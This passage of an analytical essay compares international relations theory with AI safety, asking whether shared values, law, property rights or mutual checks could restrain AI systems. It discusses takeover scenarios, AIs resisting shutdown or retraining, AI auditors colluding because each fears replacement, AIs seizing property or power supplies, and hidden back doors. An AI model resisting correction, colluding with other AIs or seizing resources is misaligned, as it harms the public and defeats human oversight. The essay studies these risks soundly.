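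In a heterogeneous system, losing a war threatens the rulers' hold on power as well as their country's borders. Each government encourages rebels in the other's country instead of fearing them. A government's opponents at home become natural allies of its foreign enemy, and some citizens may prefer defeat to the victory of a cause they reject. Compromise is difficult because each side wants to overthrow the other's regime.

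Europe's worst wars coincided with disputes about what made a government legitimate, but Aron recognized that a long and violent war can also create such disputes. He granted that Europe in 1914 looked homogeneous in many respects. He attributed the ferocity of the First World War to the balance of forces, since the independence of the European states was at stake. So even by Aron's account, similar regimes don't keep a war limited once the parties fear domination.

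### Kissinger on legitimacy

Henry Kissinger, later the US secretary of state, made a related claim in *A World Restored* (1957), a study of European diplomacy after Napoleon. In the passages reproduced in Killian's *Excerpts from A World Restored*, Kissinger argues that stability has usually come from an order that all the major powers accept as legitimate. He means that they agree on which arrangements are workable and which aims and methods are permissible in foreign policy, whether or not the order is just. They may still go to war, but they fight over their place within the order and can settle the war by negotiation.

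A revolutionary power rejects the international order itself. Kissinger says such a power is distinctive because "nothing can reassure it". It feels safe only once it has neutralised its opponents, but a state that gains complete security this way leaves all the others with none. Negotiation then fails even if everyone is sincere, because the parties don't agree on what counts as a reasonable demand. The other powers often see this too late because they assume the revolutionary power is exaggerating its grievances to get a better bargain, and so they offer concessions.

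An acceptable order therefore has to leave every power slightly dissatisfied, since one that fully satisfied a single power would be intolerable to the rest. Kissinger thought a settlement needs a balance of forces as well as agreement, to deter attacks unrelated to its terms.

This requires less similarity among states than Aron does. A monarchy and a republic could accept the same borders and rules for changing them, while two monarchies could disagree about both.

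### Waltz on survival

Kenneth Waltz thought states needed to share even less. He argued that states that want to survive and have no ruler above them will watch the balance of power closely, whatever they believe. His theory of balancing, however, fits the longer historical record poorly.

Waltz calls states "like units" in the sense that they perform the same functions, so the term doesn't mean he agreed with Aron. Every state has to make laws, raise taxes and see to its own defence, whereas each department of a company does one job and relies on the others for the rest. States can be like units in this sense even if they differ in strength, as the United States and Luxembourg do, or in ideology, as a monarchy and a communist dictatorship do.

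Waltz expected competition to make states behave more alike even when their beliefs still differed. He gives the early Soviet Union as one example. Trotsky, its first foreign minister, expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. By 1922 the Soviet government was sending diplomats to a European economic conference with instructions from Lenin to avoid big words.

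Aron and Waltz are partly answering different questions. Waltz asks whether states will oppose one that threatens to dominate them, and Aron asks how far states will go when they fight. A coalition that flattens its enemy's cities has balanced against that enemy but has shown little restraint. The political scientist John Mearsheimer concludes in *Reckless States and Realism* (2019) that Waltz's theory is better at explaining how states ought to behave than how they have behaved. Wanting to survive may therefore not be enough to make a state act prudently.

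### Three things that "shared values" can mean

Parties might share goals, rules of conduct or only an interest in survival, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Sharing a goal does not always help. Kant retells a joke in which King Francis I of France says he agrees perfectly with the Emperor Charles V, because both want Milan. The two copies of a bidding model had the same problem, since each tried to win the contract for its own client. Aron's kings shared a different sort of goal. Each wanted monarchy to survive everywhere, and one king could succeed without another losing.

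Parties that share rules may want opposite things but agree on how to pursue them, like two litigants who both accept the court's procedure. Such agreement on rules is closest to what Kissinger means by legitimacy.

An interest in survival can restrain parties that share nothing else. Suppose two rivals each score their own victory at 10, a stalemate at 5, the other's victory at 0 and mutual destruction at −100. Among the first three outcomes, whatever one gains the other loses. But if they are in a stalemate with a 5% risk of mutual destruction, each has an expected score of 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100, or −0.25. Reducing the risk to 4% raises both scores to 0.8, so they have something to negotiate about even if they dislike each other and agree only that mutual destruction is the worst outcome.

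### The wars of the French Revolution

The wars that began in 1792 fit Aron's account of heterogeneous systems well, at least at first. That summer the commander of the Austrian and Prussian armies threatened to destroy Paris if anyone harmed the royal family. In November the French assembly offered help to all peoples who wished to recover their liberty, and two months later France executed its king. Each side was now trying to change how the other was governed and appealing to the other's subjects.

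The monarchies did not stay united against the republic for long. Prussia made peace in April 1795, partly because it was busy dividing Poland with Russia and Austria. Spain, whose king was a cousin of the executed Louis XVI, made peace that July and became France's ally the following year. Spain's old rivalry with Britain explains this alliance better than ideology does. Aron could reply that the ideological distance had narrowed because the republic had become less radical by then, but the Spanish monarchy was still far from sharing the values of a government of regicides.

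Monarchies weren't especially gentle in the decades before the revolution either. Frederick the Great of Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, and the two countries fought over it for years. The homogeneous system was moderate in that the great monarchies rarely tried to abolish one another, though weak monarchies had less protection.

### The Concert of Europe

After Napoleon's defeat, the victors created three institutions, according to The National Interest's *Kissinger's Counsel*. The Quadruple Alliance united Britain, Prussia, Austria and Russia, the Holy Alliance was meant to protect monarchies from threats at home, and the Concert of Europe provided for regular conferences between governments. The victors treated France leniently and admitted it to their conferences in 1818. No two great powers fought each other until 1854, when Britain and France entered the Crimean War against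 Russia.

Kissinger thought the leniency was essential because a settlement that crushes the loser leaves a state that will never accept the order and can be restrained only by force. His counterexample is the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, which left Germany dissatisfied. The treaty also rested on national self-determination, a principle Hitler could invoke in 1938 to claim the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. The Western powers hesitated because the claim sounded fair under the rules of their own settlement. Shared rules can therefore weaken a check if a party that doesn't believe in them learns to use them to justify its claims.

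The Concert of Europe is better evidence that restraint depends on shared rules than that it depends on similar regimes. Britain had a powerful parliament and stayed out of the Holy Alliance, and in 1820 its government objected to the idea that the powers could intervene wherever a revolution broke out. France's monarchy became more liberal in 1830, widening its differences with the three eastern monarchies. Yet when the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule that year, all five powers met in London and eventually agreed to make Belgium independent and neutral. Although they disagreed about revolutions, they accepted that none of them should take Belgium.

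Having similar regimes did not keep the eastern monarchies allied either. In 1849 Russia sent an army to help the Austrian emperor put down a revolt in Hungary. Five years later Austria sided diplomatically with Russia's enemies in the Crimean War because Russian troops on the lower Danube threatened Austrian interests.

It is hard to say how much of the peace was due to rules of any kind. The powers were exhausted after two decades of war, and none was strong enough to defeat the rest. Kissinger's theory requires such a balance of power, so the Concert can't show that legitimacy would have worked without one.

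### American and Soviet arms control

The Cold War is the strongest evidence that restraint does not need shared values. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion, elections and whose system would prevail. Yet in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct line between their capitals and banned most nuclear tests. In 1972 they limited their long-range missiles and missile defences, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of shorter-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

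Aron saw no contradiction in this. Routledge's edition of *Peace and War* has a chapter called "The Enemy Partners". In a 1979 lecture excerpted on Contemporary Thinkers' *Raymond Aron* page, he described arms control as a search for ways to reduce the risk of war, especially nuclear war. His theory predicted that the superpowers would be hostile, but it did not rule out a common interest in survival.

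Cold War arms agreements worked best where each side could see what the other was doing. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the 1972 nuclear arms agreements forbade interfering with those satellites. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. Both sides wanted limits because they feared nuclear war, but that fear didn't give them a reason to keep promises the other side couldn't check.

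Values may still have affected how far the restraint went. The early agreements mostly capped weapons or slowed their growth, and the deep cuts came after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to liberalise the Soviet Union. The superpowers were also much less restrained outside their own territory, where they armed opposite sides in wars from Angola to Afghanistan.

### Counting disputes between similar states

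With so few cases, a determined writer can find support for almost any theory, so political scientists have also compared many pairs of states statistically. They usually measure how alike the two regimes were each year and check which pairs went to war or had a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Suzanne Werner did this for the years 1816 to 1985 in *The Effects of Political Similarity on the Onset of Militarized Disputes* (2000). She found that similar pairs were less likely to get into disputes, even after allowing for the tendency of democracies not to fight each other.

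Later work by David Altman and colleagues suggests that the effect depends on the kind of regime. They placed states on a continuous scale of democracy instead of sorting them into democracies and non-democracies. According to Inkstick's *Checking in on Democratic Peace Part II*, pairs with a higher average level of democracy were less likely to go to war, and clear autocracies also seldom fought each other. Similarity seemed to do little to prevent war between states that were both partly democratic and partly autocratic. Ethiopia and Eritrea, for example, were both becoming more pluralistic in the 1990s but fought a bloody border war from 1998 to 2000.

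If likeness alone were enough, it should restrain states in the middle too. Aron's point about custom may explain why it doesn't. Many of these states are alike mainly in being unpredictable, because they are changing from one system to another and their neighbours can't rely on settled habits.

Similar states may also be at peace for reasons other than their similarity. In *Common Interests or Common Polities?* (1997), Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found that democracies had fewer disputes with each other than other pairs of states did, but only after the Second World War. They attributed this to the Cold War, which gave most democracies a common enemy.

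An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose allied pairs have a dispute in 1% of years and other pairs in 4%, and likeness has no effect. If 60% of similar pairs are allied, they will have disputes in 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.2%, of years. If only 20% of dissimilar pairs are allied, their rate will be 3.4%. Similar pairs would appear about a third less prone to disputes, but only because more of them are allied.

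Controlling for alliances by comparing allied pairs only with other allied pairs removes part of the effect being measured if states became allies because their regimes were similar. Power and distance also bias the comparison. Two weak states on different continents can hardly fight, however much they differ, so including them makes difference look safer than it is. Neighbours often have similar regimes and also have more to fight about, which makes similarity look more dangerous than it is. The statistics give some support to Aron, but they can't establish how large the effect is among states, let alone among parties that aren't states.

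Mark Haas tried to avoid part of this problem in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), which uses case studies from 1789 to 1989. He argues that leaders feel more threatened by a state the more its ideology differs from their own, partly because they expect it to be hostile and partly because its success might encourage their opponents at home. The most useful evidence comes from comparing politicians within one country. In the 1930s, many British and French conservatives feared the Soviet Union more than Nazi Germany, while many on the left feared Germany more. Both groups faced the same balance of power, so it can't explain why they disagreed.

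That episode also shows a danger in letting values decide whom to watch. The conservatives' distaste for communism made an alliance with Moscow harder to arrange when Germany most needed restraining. A party that judges threats by ideological distance may overlook a strong rival whose ideology it likes. Ideological distance can also be hard to measure separately from the quarrel. China and the Soviet Union began the 1950s as communist allies and fought along their border in 1969. By then, each was accusing the other of betraying communism. Their ideological differences helped divide them, but the rivalry also gave both sides a reason to exaggerate those differences.

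### Agreement at someone else's expense

When parties restrain each other because they share a goal, they may harm people outside the agreement. Liberals had some justification for calling the Holy Alliance a conspiracy of kings against peoples. Austrian troops put down a revolution in Naples in 1821, and a French army restored the Spanish king's absolute power in 1823. Aron saw the same pattern in Hungary in 1956, where the Soviet Union intervened and in effect claimed a right to suppress revolts against communist rule throughout Eastern Europe.

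Russia, Prussia and Austria did not even need a revolution to suppress as a reason to partition Poland. In 1772 each took a share of Polish territory, which spared them a war over who should have it, and by 1795 they had divided up the rest. Their restraint towards each other was real, but it did not protect Poland, which ceased to exist as a state.

A common enemy can unite parties with almost no values in common, as when Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Hitler. But that alliance broke up soon after it won. Rulers who all fear revolution have a reason to keep helping each other as long as the fear lasts.

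### Where the comparison with AI systems breaks down

Waltz can assume that states want to survive because a state that loses its territory usually ceases to exist. Survival was the one interest that the superpowers clearly shared. An AI system that is indifferent to shutdown, or has a backup, may lack that interest, and developers who worry about systems resisting shutdown would not want to instill it.

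Shared rules might be easier to arrange among AI systems than among states. The diplomats of 1815 relied on customs that had taken generations to develop, whereas a developer can train the same rule into a new model in weeks. But companies replace their models every few months, so one version's record of keeping the rule may be weak evidence that the next will keep it.

An AI auditor's job is to protect the company and the public, who are in much the same position as the Poles or the Spanish liberals. Two AI systems that both feared being replaced might treat each other with great moderation, as Aron's kings did, because each would see the people who could replace it as the greater danger.

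## Whether law and property can restrain agents with different values

Some writers hope that humans and AI systems could live together as the great powers did after 1815. Those powers kept the peace and accepted common rules for dealing with one another, though they disagreed about revolutions. An AI doesn't have to care about people to leave their property alone if theft would hurt its own business. If enough AIs had such reasons, it would matter less whether developers gave them good values.

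### Hanson's case for law

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people living with robots should care much more about whether both sides accept a shared law than about what the robots want. The law must settle disputes well enough to keep either side from turning to predation or revolution. If robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, people need not care much what that is. Robots' tastes still matter somewhat, because it helps to have neighbours who dislike the things that get crowded, such as your favourite beach, and like the things that become cheaper as more people buy them.

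Hanson applied this even to a time when robots are vastly more capable than people. Humans would then be like retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to sell and so mostly want the locals to respect their savings. A longer extract in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* adds the condition that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to us. Hanson expected that our "retirement income" would then buy a comfortable, if not central, place in a rich enough economy.

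Whether law and property can protect humans from robots with different values depends heavily on whether both live under the same laws. A foreign retiree is fairly safe in a country where the same courts protect her savings and everyone else's, because the locals can't easily corrupt those courts without endangering themselves. If robots had one law for each other and another for humans, they could abolish the law for humans without losing their own protection.

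*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, starts from a calculation that seems to count against his view. An agent able to take a human's property would apparently do so whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more to the agent than anything the human might produce. Suppose a farm yields 10 a year under a human farmer and 100 under an AI, and that stealing the farm and replacing the farmer costs the equivalent of 30 a year. Stealing would leave the AI with 70 a year, far more than the farmer could produce. The reply's author had expected law to protect us only while AI was about as weak as we are, but came to take Hanson's view somewhat more seriously. The calculation leaves out how other owners would react to the theft.

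### Why a thief might fear for its own property

Guive Assadi bases the argument of *The case for AI property rights* on that reaction. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages, own property and make contracts.

The argument starts from the economic benefits of secure property. People don't have to settle every day who sleeps in which house, and they have a reason to work and invest. A restaurant owner who expects to lose the business tomorrow may not bother to clean the floor tonight.

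If the powerful take everything from one group of owners, the others will wonder whether they are next. Even those who feel safe will find less to buy, because their suppliers will stop investing. Assadi gives the example of Alaskans, whose property is worth about a trillion dollars. People in the other 49 American states could change the constitution to let them seize it, and they would win a war over it. Some of them care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because the seizure would destroy everyone's trust in property.

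Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't account for all of the collapse, but Lenin found it damaging enough to abandon it.

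AIs that own property would have their own reasons to protect human property. Suppose humans no longer do any useful work and live off their investments, while three kinds of AI do everything. The weakest kind can expect newer models to replace it eventually, and it will then live off its property too. It therefore has reason to oppose a rule that the strong may take property from the useless. The strongest kind may never become useless, but it still buys the work of the weaker kinds, which might refuse to work or demand higher pay after seeing humans lose their property.

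None of this requires the AIs to like humans or share their aims. Assadi's example is an AI that wants only paperclips. It would prefer to turn the whole world into paperclips, but a revolution might fail, whereas it can certainly take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Assadi also denies that respect for property is an innate human value that AIs would have to copy. Hunter-gatherers generally expect a successful hunter to share the kill, and may ridicule, shun or murder one who refuses.

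A small model shows how much fear the argument needs. Suppose humans own a share h of all property and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the humans' share and divide it in proportion to what each already has, an AI with wealth w ends up with w/(1 − h). Suppose the seizure also creates a chance q that this AI later loses everything. It then expects

(1 − q) × w/(1 − h),

which is more than w only if q is less than h. If humans own half of everything, the AI gains from the seizure unless the added risk is above 50%. If humans own 2%, an added risk of 3% is enough to put it off. The model leaves out the cost of fighting and the damage to the economy, both of which make seizure less attractive. So the richer AIs become in comparison with us, the less fear it takes to protect us, as long as the seizure makes them fear for themselves at all.

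Having many AIs also creates a danger. Filan suggested that each AI might have a small chance, say 0.5%, of stealing from humans anyway, and that one theft could make the next seem more acceptable. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 independent AIs steals is about 63%. Assadi granted this was somewhat concerning, but thought the AIs might police one another to protect the system.

### Three other rules the AIs might settle on

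Assadi treats the security of all property as a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because everyone expects the others to. Assadi also considers three different rules that the AIs could converge on instead.

In one scenario, a single superintelligent AI owns everything. An AI that doesn't need the rest of the economy loses nothing by stealing, because it doesn't matter to the AI if the theft frightens others. Assadi accepts that property rights would be of little use against such an AI and argues only that it probably won't appear.

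Another possible rule gives property only to AIs that are far better than humans at coordinating. Assadi replies that big differences in sophistication don't usually lead to theft within one legal system. An ice cream seller on the beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software and could never organise hundreds of thousands of people, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Variety among the AIs would also work against such a rule. If they range from slightly better than humans at coordinating to vastly better, there is no obvious place to draw the line, and every AI near the bottom has to worry about being denied property.

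The remaining rule gives property to AIs because they are AIs. Assadi points out that people could divide the world in countless ways and few of those divisions lead to war. If many kinds of AI develop gradually and join organisations that also employ humans, the natural coalitions may include both humans and AIs. A bank's human and AI staff could have more in common with each other than with the staff of a rival bank. Assadi thinks that giving AIs no rights would make the division between AIs and humans much more prominent. Slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, because slavery had already divided everyone into two groups.

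The proposal still depends partly on values. Filan asked why a company would spend a fortune training an AI that could then keep its wages. Assadi mainly answered that the company would train the AI to want to hand over its wages, which gives the company a commercial reason to get alignment right. Filan replied that a company able to do that could presumably make the AI safe in other ways too. Assadi agreed that property rights would have little point if alignment were sure to last, but expects AIs' values to drift over many generations. On this view, shared values protect people at first and property law protects them as those values fade, so people would have to set up the law before they needed it.

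### Trade as a reason not to attack

Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs that worry about one another. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue, but their reason would apply even to a single AI. They start with a game in which humans and AIs each decide once whether to attack the other. An attack by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. An attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

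| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes the two sides towards this game. An AI is its owner's property, and an owner has good reason to replace an AI whose goals are slightly wrong with one whose goals are better. The AI therefore already expects the worst outcome, being replaced, so threatening to punish it for misbehaving does not deter it further.

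A promise not to delete or retrain AIs needlessly can solve the problem only for some payoffs. Suppose that under the promise, when humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey, the AIs get 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and the humans prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone for 3,000. This works only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. If a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no division satisfies both sides. The promise is also hard to believe, because every concession to the AIs leaves the humans with less and they could withdraw it later.

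Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a sale like this, but not a treaty against human extinction, because the winner would control the court or no one would be left to sue. In the model, each sale is worth 3 to each side and leaves both able to trade again, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start.

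Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more sales were needed, but it can matter more than that. If each sale has a chance c of being the last, trade is worth 3/c in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if c is below 0.06%. If c is 0.1%, trade is worth at most 3,000 however patient the two sides are, and attacking is worth more. The figures are only illustrative, but trade can restrain an AI only if the AI expects it to last.

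Even very valuable trade doesn't rule out war. If each side expects the other to attack, each still does better by attacking, so the game has become a stag hunt. With trade worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%, a threshold that rises to about 83% when trade is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights early would help by showing that humans intended to trade.

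### What humans would have to sell

For trade to last, humans must have something AIs want to buy. Humans could sell land and machines, but only once, so Salib and Goldstein base their case mainly on human labour. They argue that labour could stay valuable even if AIs became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while her accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, since half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

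An AI's time is less scarce because it can copy itself, but the copies need chips and electricity. If chips are the limit, an AI may prefer to pay humans to maintain its data centre and save its computing time for whatever it values most. Humans can live without AI chips but not without energy. If energy is the limit, an AI that does the maintenance more efficiently than humans has no reason to spend energy on keeping them alive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails in this case and that the AI would do best to seize the world's power supply.

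Another danger is that AIs will use their earnings to become so strong that they no longer need to trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest that, along with rights, AIs should have legal duties, such as reporting how they use their computing power and not improving their own capabilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how far a breach had moved the AI towards being ungovernable, even if it had done no harm yet.

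Assadi's proposal is meant to apply even after humans stop working, since people don't need to work to have secure property. The two arguments also treat likeness among AIs differently. Salib and Goldstein model all AIs as one player, and point out that this may be accurate if the AIs are copies with identical goals that can coordinate. A population of copies would still have a reason to trade with humans, but it would contain no weaker AIs that fear losing their own property after humans lose theirs.

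### Whether AIs would put humans in a separate category

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could have a strict law of property that excludes humans. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that humans never respected the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, did not respect that of people from other cultures. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen, you don't conclude that the farmer is a thief who might rob you. Two AIs could likewise respect each other's property completely and still take ours, because they would have no reason to agree that most of the Earth belongs to slow creatures who can't defend it well.

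In another example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founders give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They can't say when or how the human residents would change this arrangement, but they are confident that the mice would not stay in charge. Hume had made a similar point about creatures too weak to resist us. The example of the hen illustrates a further point, that the strong can rob such creatures without trusting one another any less.

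Assadi, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Katja Grace, blamed our treatment of animals on our inability to communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for us if we could explain the job and what they would get in return. We might offer mosquitoes artificial blood to leave us alone. AIs can talk to us, so they could make such bargains. Filan answered that the most useful bargains among AIs might involve ideas as far beyond us as a joint-stock company is beyond an ant. Assadi thought we could still take part in the simpler ones, as the ice cream seller does.

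Filan then pointed out that some animals do seem to understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill pigs anyway. Assadi replied that animals kill too, so they don't keep the rule they would benefit from. This answer is weak, because Assadi's argument depended on what other owners would fear for themselves, not on whether the victims keep rules. Assadi's better answer was that until recently, almost nobody thought humans would have more capable successors who might follow our example, whereas every AI will know that newer models are coming.

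The fate of the Cherokee is a harder case for Assadi. By Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson encouraged the Cherokee to take up modern farming so that they would need less land. They did, and they set up a government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration later broke the treaties and removed them to Oklahoma. Assadi regards this as a damaging mistake, because other tribes learned from it that they could not trust the United States. But white Americans did not come to distrust one another as a result. Their titles stayed secure, and they invested heavily in the land they had taken.

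Assadi's clearest example of total dispossession is Tasmania, where colonists killed or removed nearly all of the Aboriginal population in the nineteenth century. Assadi attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system, and expects neither condition to hold if AIs join our economy gradually. The Cherokee had at least partly joined the American system, with treaties, farms and a government, and still lost their land.

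A theft therefore seems to frighten mainly owners who think they resemble the victim. Every American would feel threatened by the seizure of Alaska, because Alaskans are Americans like them. For Assadi's argument to work, some AIs must see themselves in us, perhaps as weak or ageing owners, and consider that resemblance more important than the difference between a human and a machine. If the AIs are all very similar to one another and very different from us, robbing us gives them little evidence about their own future.

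Researchers could test this by letting AI agents earn and invest in a simulated economy, then having the strongest agents seize one group's property. In some runs the victims would be humans, and in others they would be weaker AIs with the same wealth and job. If the remaining agents cut their investment equally in both cases, that would support Assadi. If they cut it only when the victims were AIs, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. The experiment should also vary how the instructions describe the groups, because some models in Kundu and colleagues' games cooperated based on meaningless similarity scores, and such models might also respond to the label "AI".

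### How quickly AI gains power

Assadi's argument holds only if AIs depend for a long time on an economy that includes humans and weaker AIs. One AI that rapidly overtook everyone else would not need that economy. Assadi discusses this possibility using a quantity r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of the total research done on it. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, AIs that do the research themselves improve faster and faster if r is above 1, while progress fizzles out if r is below 1.

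Assadi estimated about a 50% chance that r had recently been above 1, but only a 5 to 10% chance of such an explosion. Recent progress also relied on more chips and more outside data. During an explosion there would be no time to build many chips, and the AIs would have to produce their own data, which works better for chess than for geography.

That estimate dates from January 2026, before METR found that AI was probably already speeding up progress at Anthropic. The finding makes a rapid takeover look more likely, but it doesn't establish the value of r when the supply of chips is fixed. The most informative experiment would hold computing power constant, let AIs do the research, and measure whether each doubling of efficiency took less time than the one before.

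Assadi's weaker AIs protect us because they own property and expect to keep it after better models replace them. But developers now withdraw most models within a few years, and the models own nothing. If that continues, there may be no ageing AIs with savings to protect, even if progress is slow. An economy in which several generations of AI worked side by side and kept their earnings would be much closer to the one Assadi describes.

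In the interview, Assadi put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly surpasses the rest of the world economy. These are guesses, but they show that even Assadi doesn't think law would be enough in every case.

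### Whether AIs can verify one another's promises

People rely on general rules about property partly because they can't see who is planning to rob them. A neighbour's theft from someone else is a useful warning that they could be next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have better information, because they may be able to inspect one another's minds. An AI that could confirm that its partner would rob humans but never another AI would have no reason to treat a robbery of humans as a warning.

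Assadi doubts that inspection will be so reliable. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and reading another system's weights may reveal no more than scanning a person's brain. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it, and a less capable partner might be unable to check the design. Rational parties also fail to reach bargains when they would lose an advantage by revealing their true strength, and greater intelligence doesn't remove that problem.

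A more modest technique would be to simulate a possible partner in a thousand situations and see whether it cheats. Assadi thinks this would be useful, but thinks AIs could also do it to humans, at least roughly, by training a model on what a person has written and done. If so, humans could still take part. Filan expects simulating AIs to take far fewer resources. He also thinks it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already discovered every major way of coordinating, so AIs may find one that humans can't use, just as animals can't use language.

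If only some AIs could use a new method, the others would have the same reason as humans to fear exclusion, so variety among AIs would again help us. Variety would help less if inspection worked best between models of similar design. Models might then trust mainly others in their own family, and a few large families could divide the world between them.

Researchers could test how well inspection works by training some models to keep agreements and others to break them under a rare condition. One AI would examine a model's weights, another would see only a record of its behaviour, and each would predict whether the model would keep its agreements. Human experts with the same tools would then make the same predictions. If the AI that saw the weights did much better than the other AI and the human experts, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If the human experts did as well as that AI,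 better inspection might let humans make reliable agreements with AIs too.

### Whether checks among AIs would protect humans

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, takes a hopeful view of a world with many kinds of AI in its book *Gaming the Future*. The book is about technologies that could help humans and AIs cooperate voluntarily and defend themselves. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, calls for a framework that can handle many intelligences with many different goals. Madison similarly hoped that a large republic would contain too many interests for any one of them to take over.

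But AIs could check one another well and still govern humans unchecked. Russia, Prussia and Austria restrained one another while they divided up Poland. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison calls dependence on the people the "primary control" on a government and treats the checks between branches as a supplement in case it fails. A government normally depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and work as well as votes. If AIs supplied all of these, the branches might keep checking one another even though the government no longer depended on the people.

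AIs could also find it much easier to deal with one another than with us. They might exchange detailed internal representations instead of words, and agree in seconds on a contract that would take us a month. Even AIs that aren't hostile to humans might gradually stop including us in their agreements because we would be slow and unreliable partners.

A rule that all dealings must be voluntary does not settle what counts as interference. Computers give off heat, so a large enough population of AIs could warm the planet until farming became difficult, even though no single AI had taken anything from anyone. Someone would have to decide whether this violated the farmers' rights, and in a world run by AIs the judges would probably be AIs.

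Owners can also lose property legally. Much of the British aristocracy lost its estates in the twentieth century because of falling rents and inheritance taxes, even though property in general remained secure. Humans who owned a great deal but did no useful work would likewise depend on others choosing not to tax their wealth away. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs could have secure property without the vote, since governments rarely tax foreign companies or immigrants to ruin, although neither can vote in most elections. Ruinous taxes would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Idle human owners could not count on the same protection, because they would have little to trade.

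Checks among AIs protect us only if some of the AIs lose something when we do. In the office with three AI systems, neither auditor loses anything when the payments system steals from the company. An auditor with savings in the company's shares would have a reason to object, whatever its values. An AI with human customers, employers or business partners would be in a similar position. Differences among AIs help us only if they lead some AIs to side with humans against others. AIs whose wealth depends only on one another could differ in every other respect and still have no reason to side with us.

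## Proposals for unlike AI systems to check one another, and how agents behave in that role

Designers can give AI systems the job of checking one another now, without waiting for an economy in which some AIs lose when humans do. Several proposals aim to make the checker unlike the system it checks, whether in its job, in how its mind works or in who built it.

### Different jobs

Drexler's specialised systems, which propose and criticise plans for humans to choose between, are part of a larger scheme modelled on human organisations, which he calls an "agency architecture" in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. If a city used it to build a flood barrier, specialised agents would carry out the chosen design in small steps, competing on reliability, cost and speed. Other systems would monitor the budget, schedule and regulations and report to the humans, who could revise the plan.

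In this design humans act on every finding, so an overseeing system needs no power to punish anyone. It only has to report honestly, and the humans have to understand the report. Drexler also asks for diverse systems, but a company in a hurry could separate the jobs and still fill them all with copies of one model, which would bring back correlated error.

The architecture also places no check on the humans who choose the plans. Drexler accepts that people who use AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious, and concludes that a safe world needs both well-behaved AI and strong defences. He suggests simulated war games in which some systems look for ways to attack and others look for ways to stop those attacks.

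Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, start from a harder case, in which agents belonging to many different people do business with one another over the internet. No single owner can inspect or direct them all. Ruan and Zhang worry that the agents will plan the work, carry it out and judge the results among themselves, without any human being able to follow what happened.

The proposed remedy is to separate three powers. Agents legislate by proposing, debating and voting on rules for a job. The result is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can read and that runs automatically. Ordinary software then executes the job within the contract's limits. Humans adjudicate, and every agent has a registered human owner who receives the rewards and penalties for its actions. Agents decide matters such as budgets and deadlines, but humans set the terms for evaluating agents, including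 the deposit an agent must put down and the point at which its work is frozen.

Each branch sees only part of the process. The legislators see how well jobs went but not the internal state of the software, and those who carry out a job see the contract but not the debate behind it. The human judges see the votes and the audit trail but can't give orders to the other branches. If the judges fail to act on a warning, software freezes the suspect work. An agent that performs badly gradually loses its reputation and therefore its future jobs.

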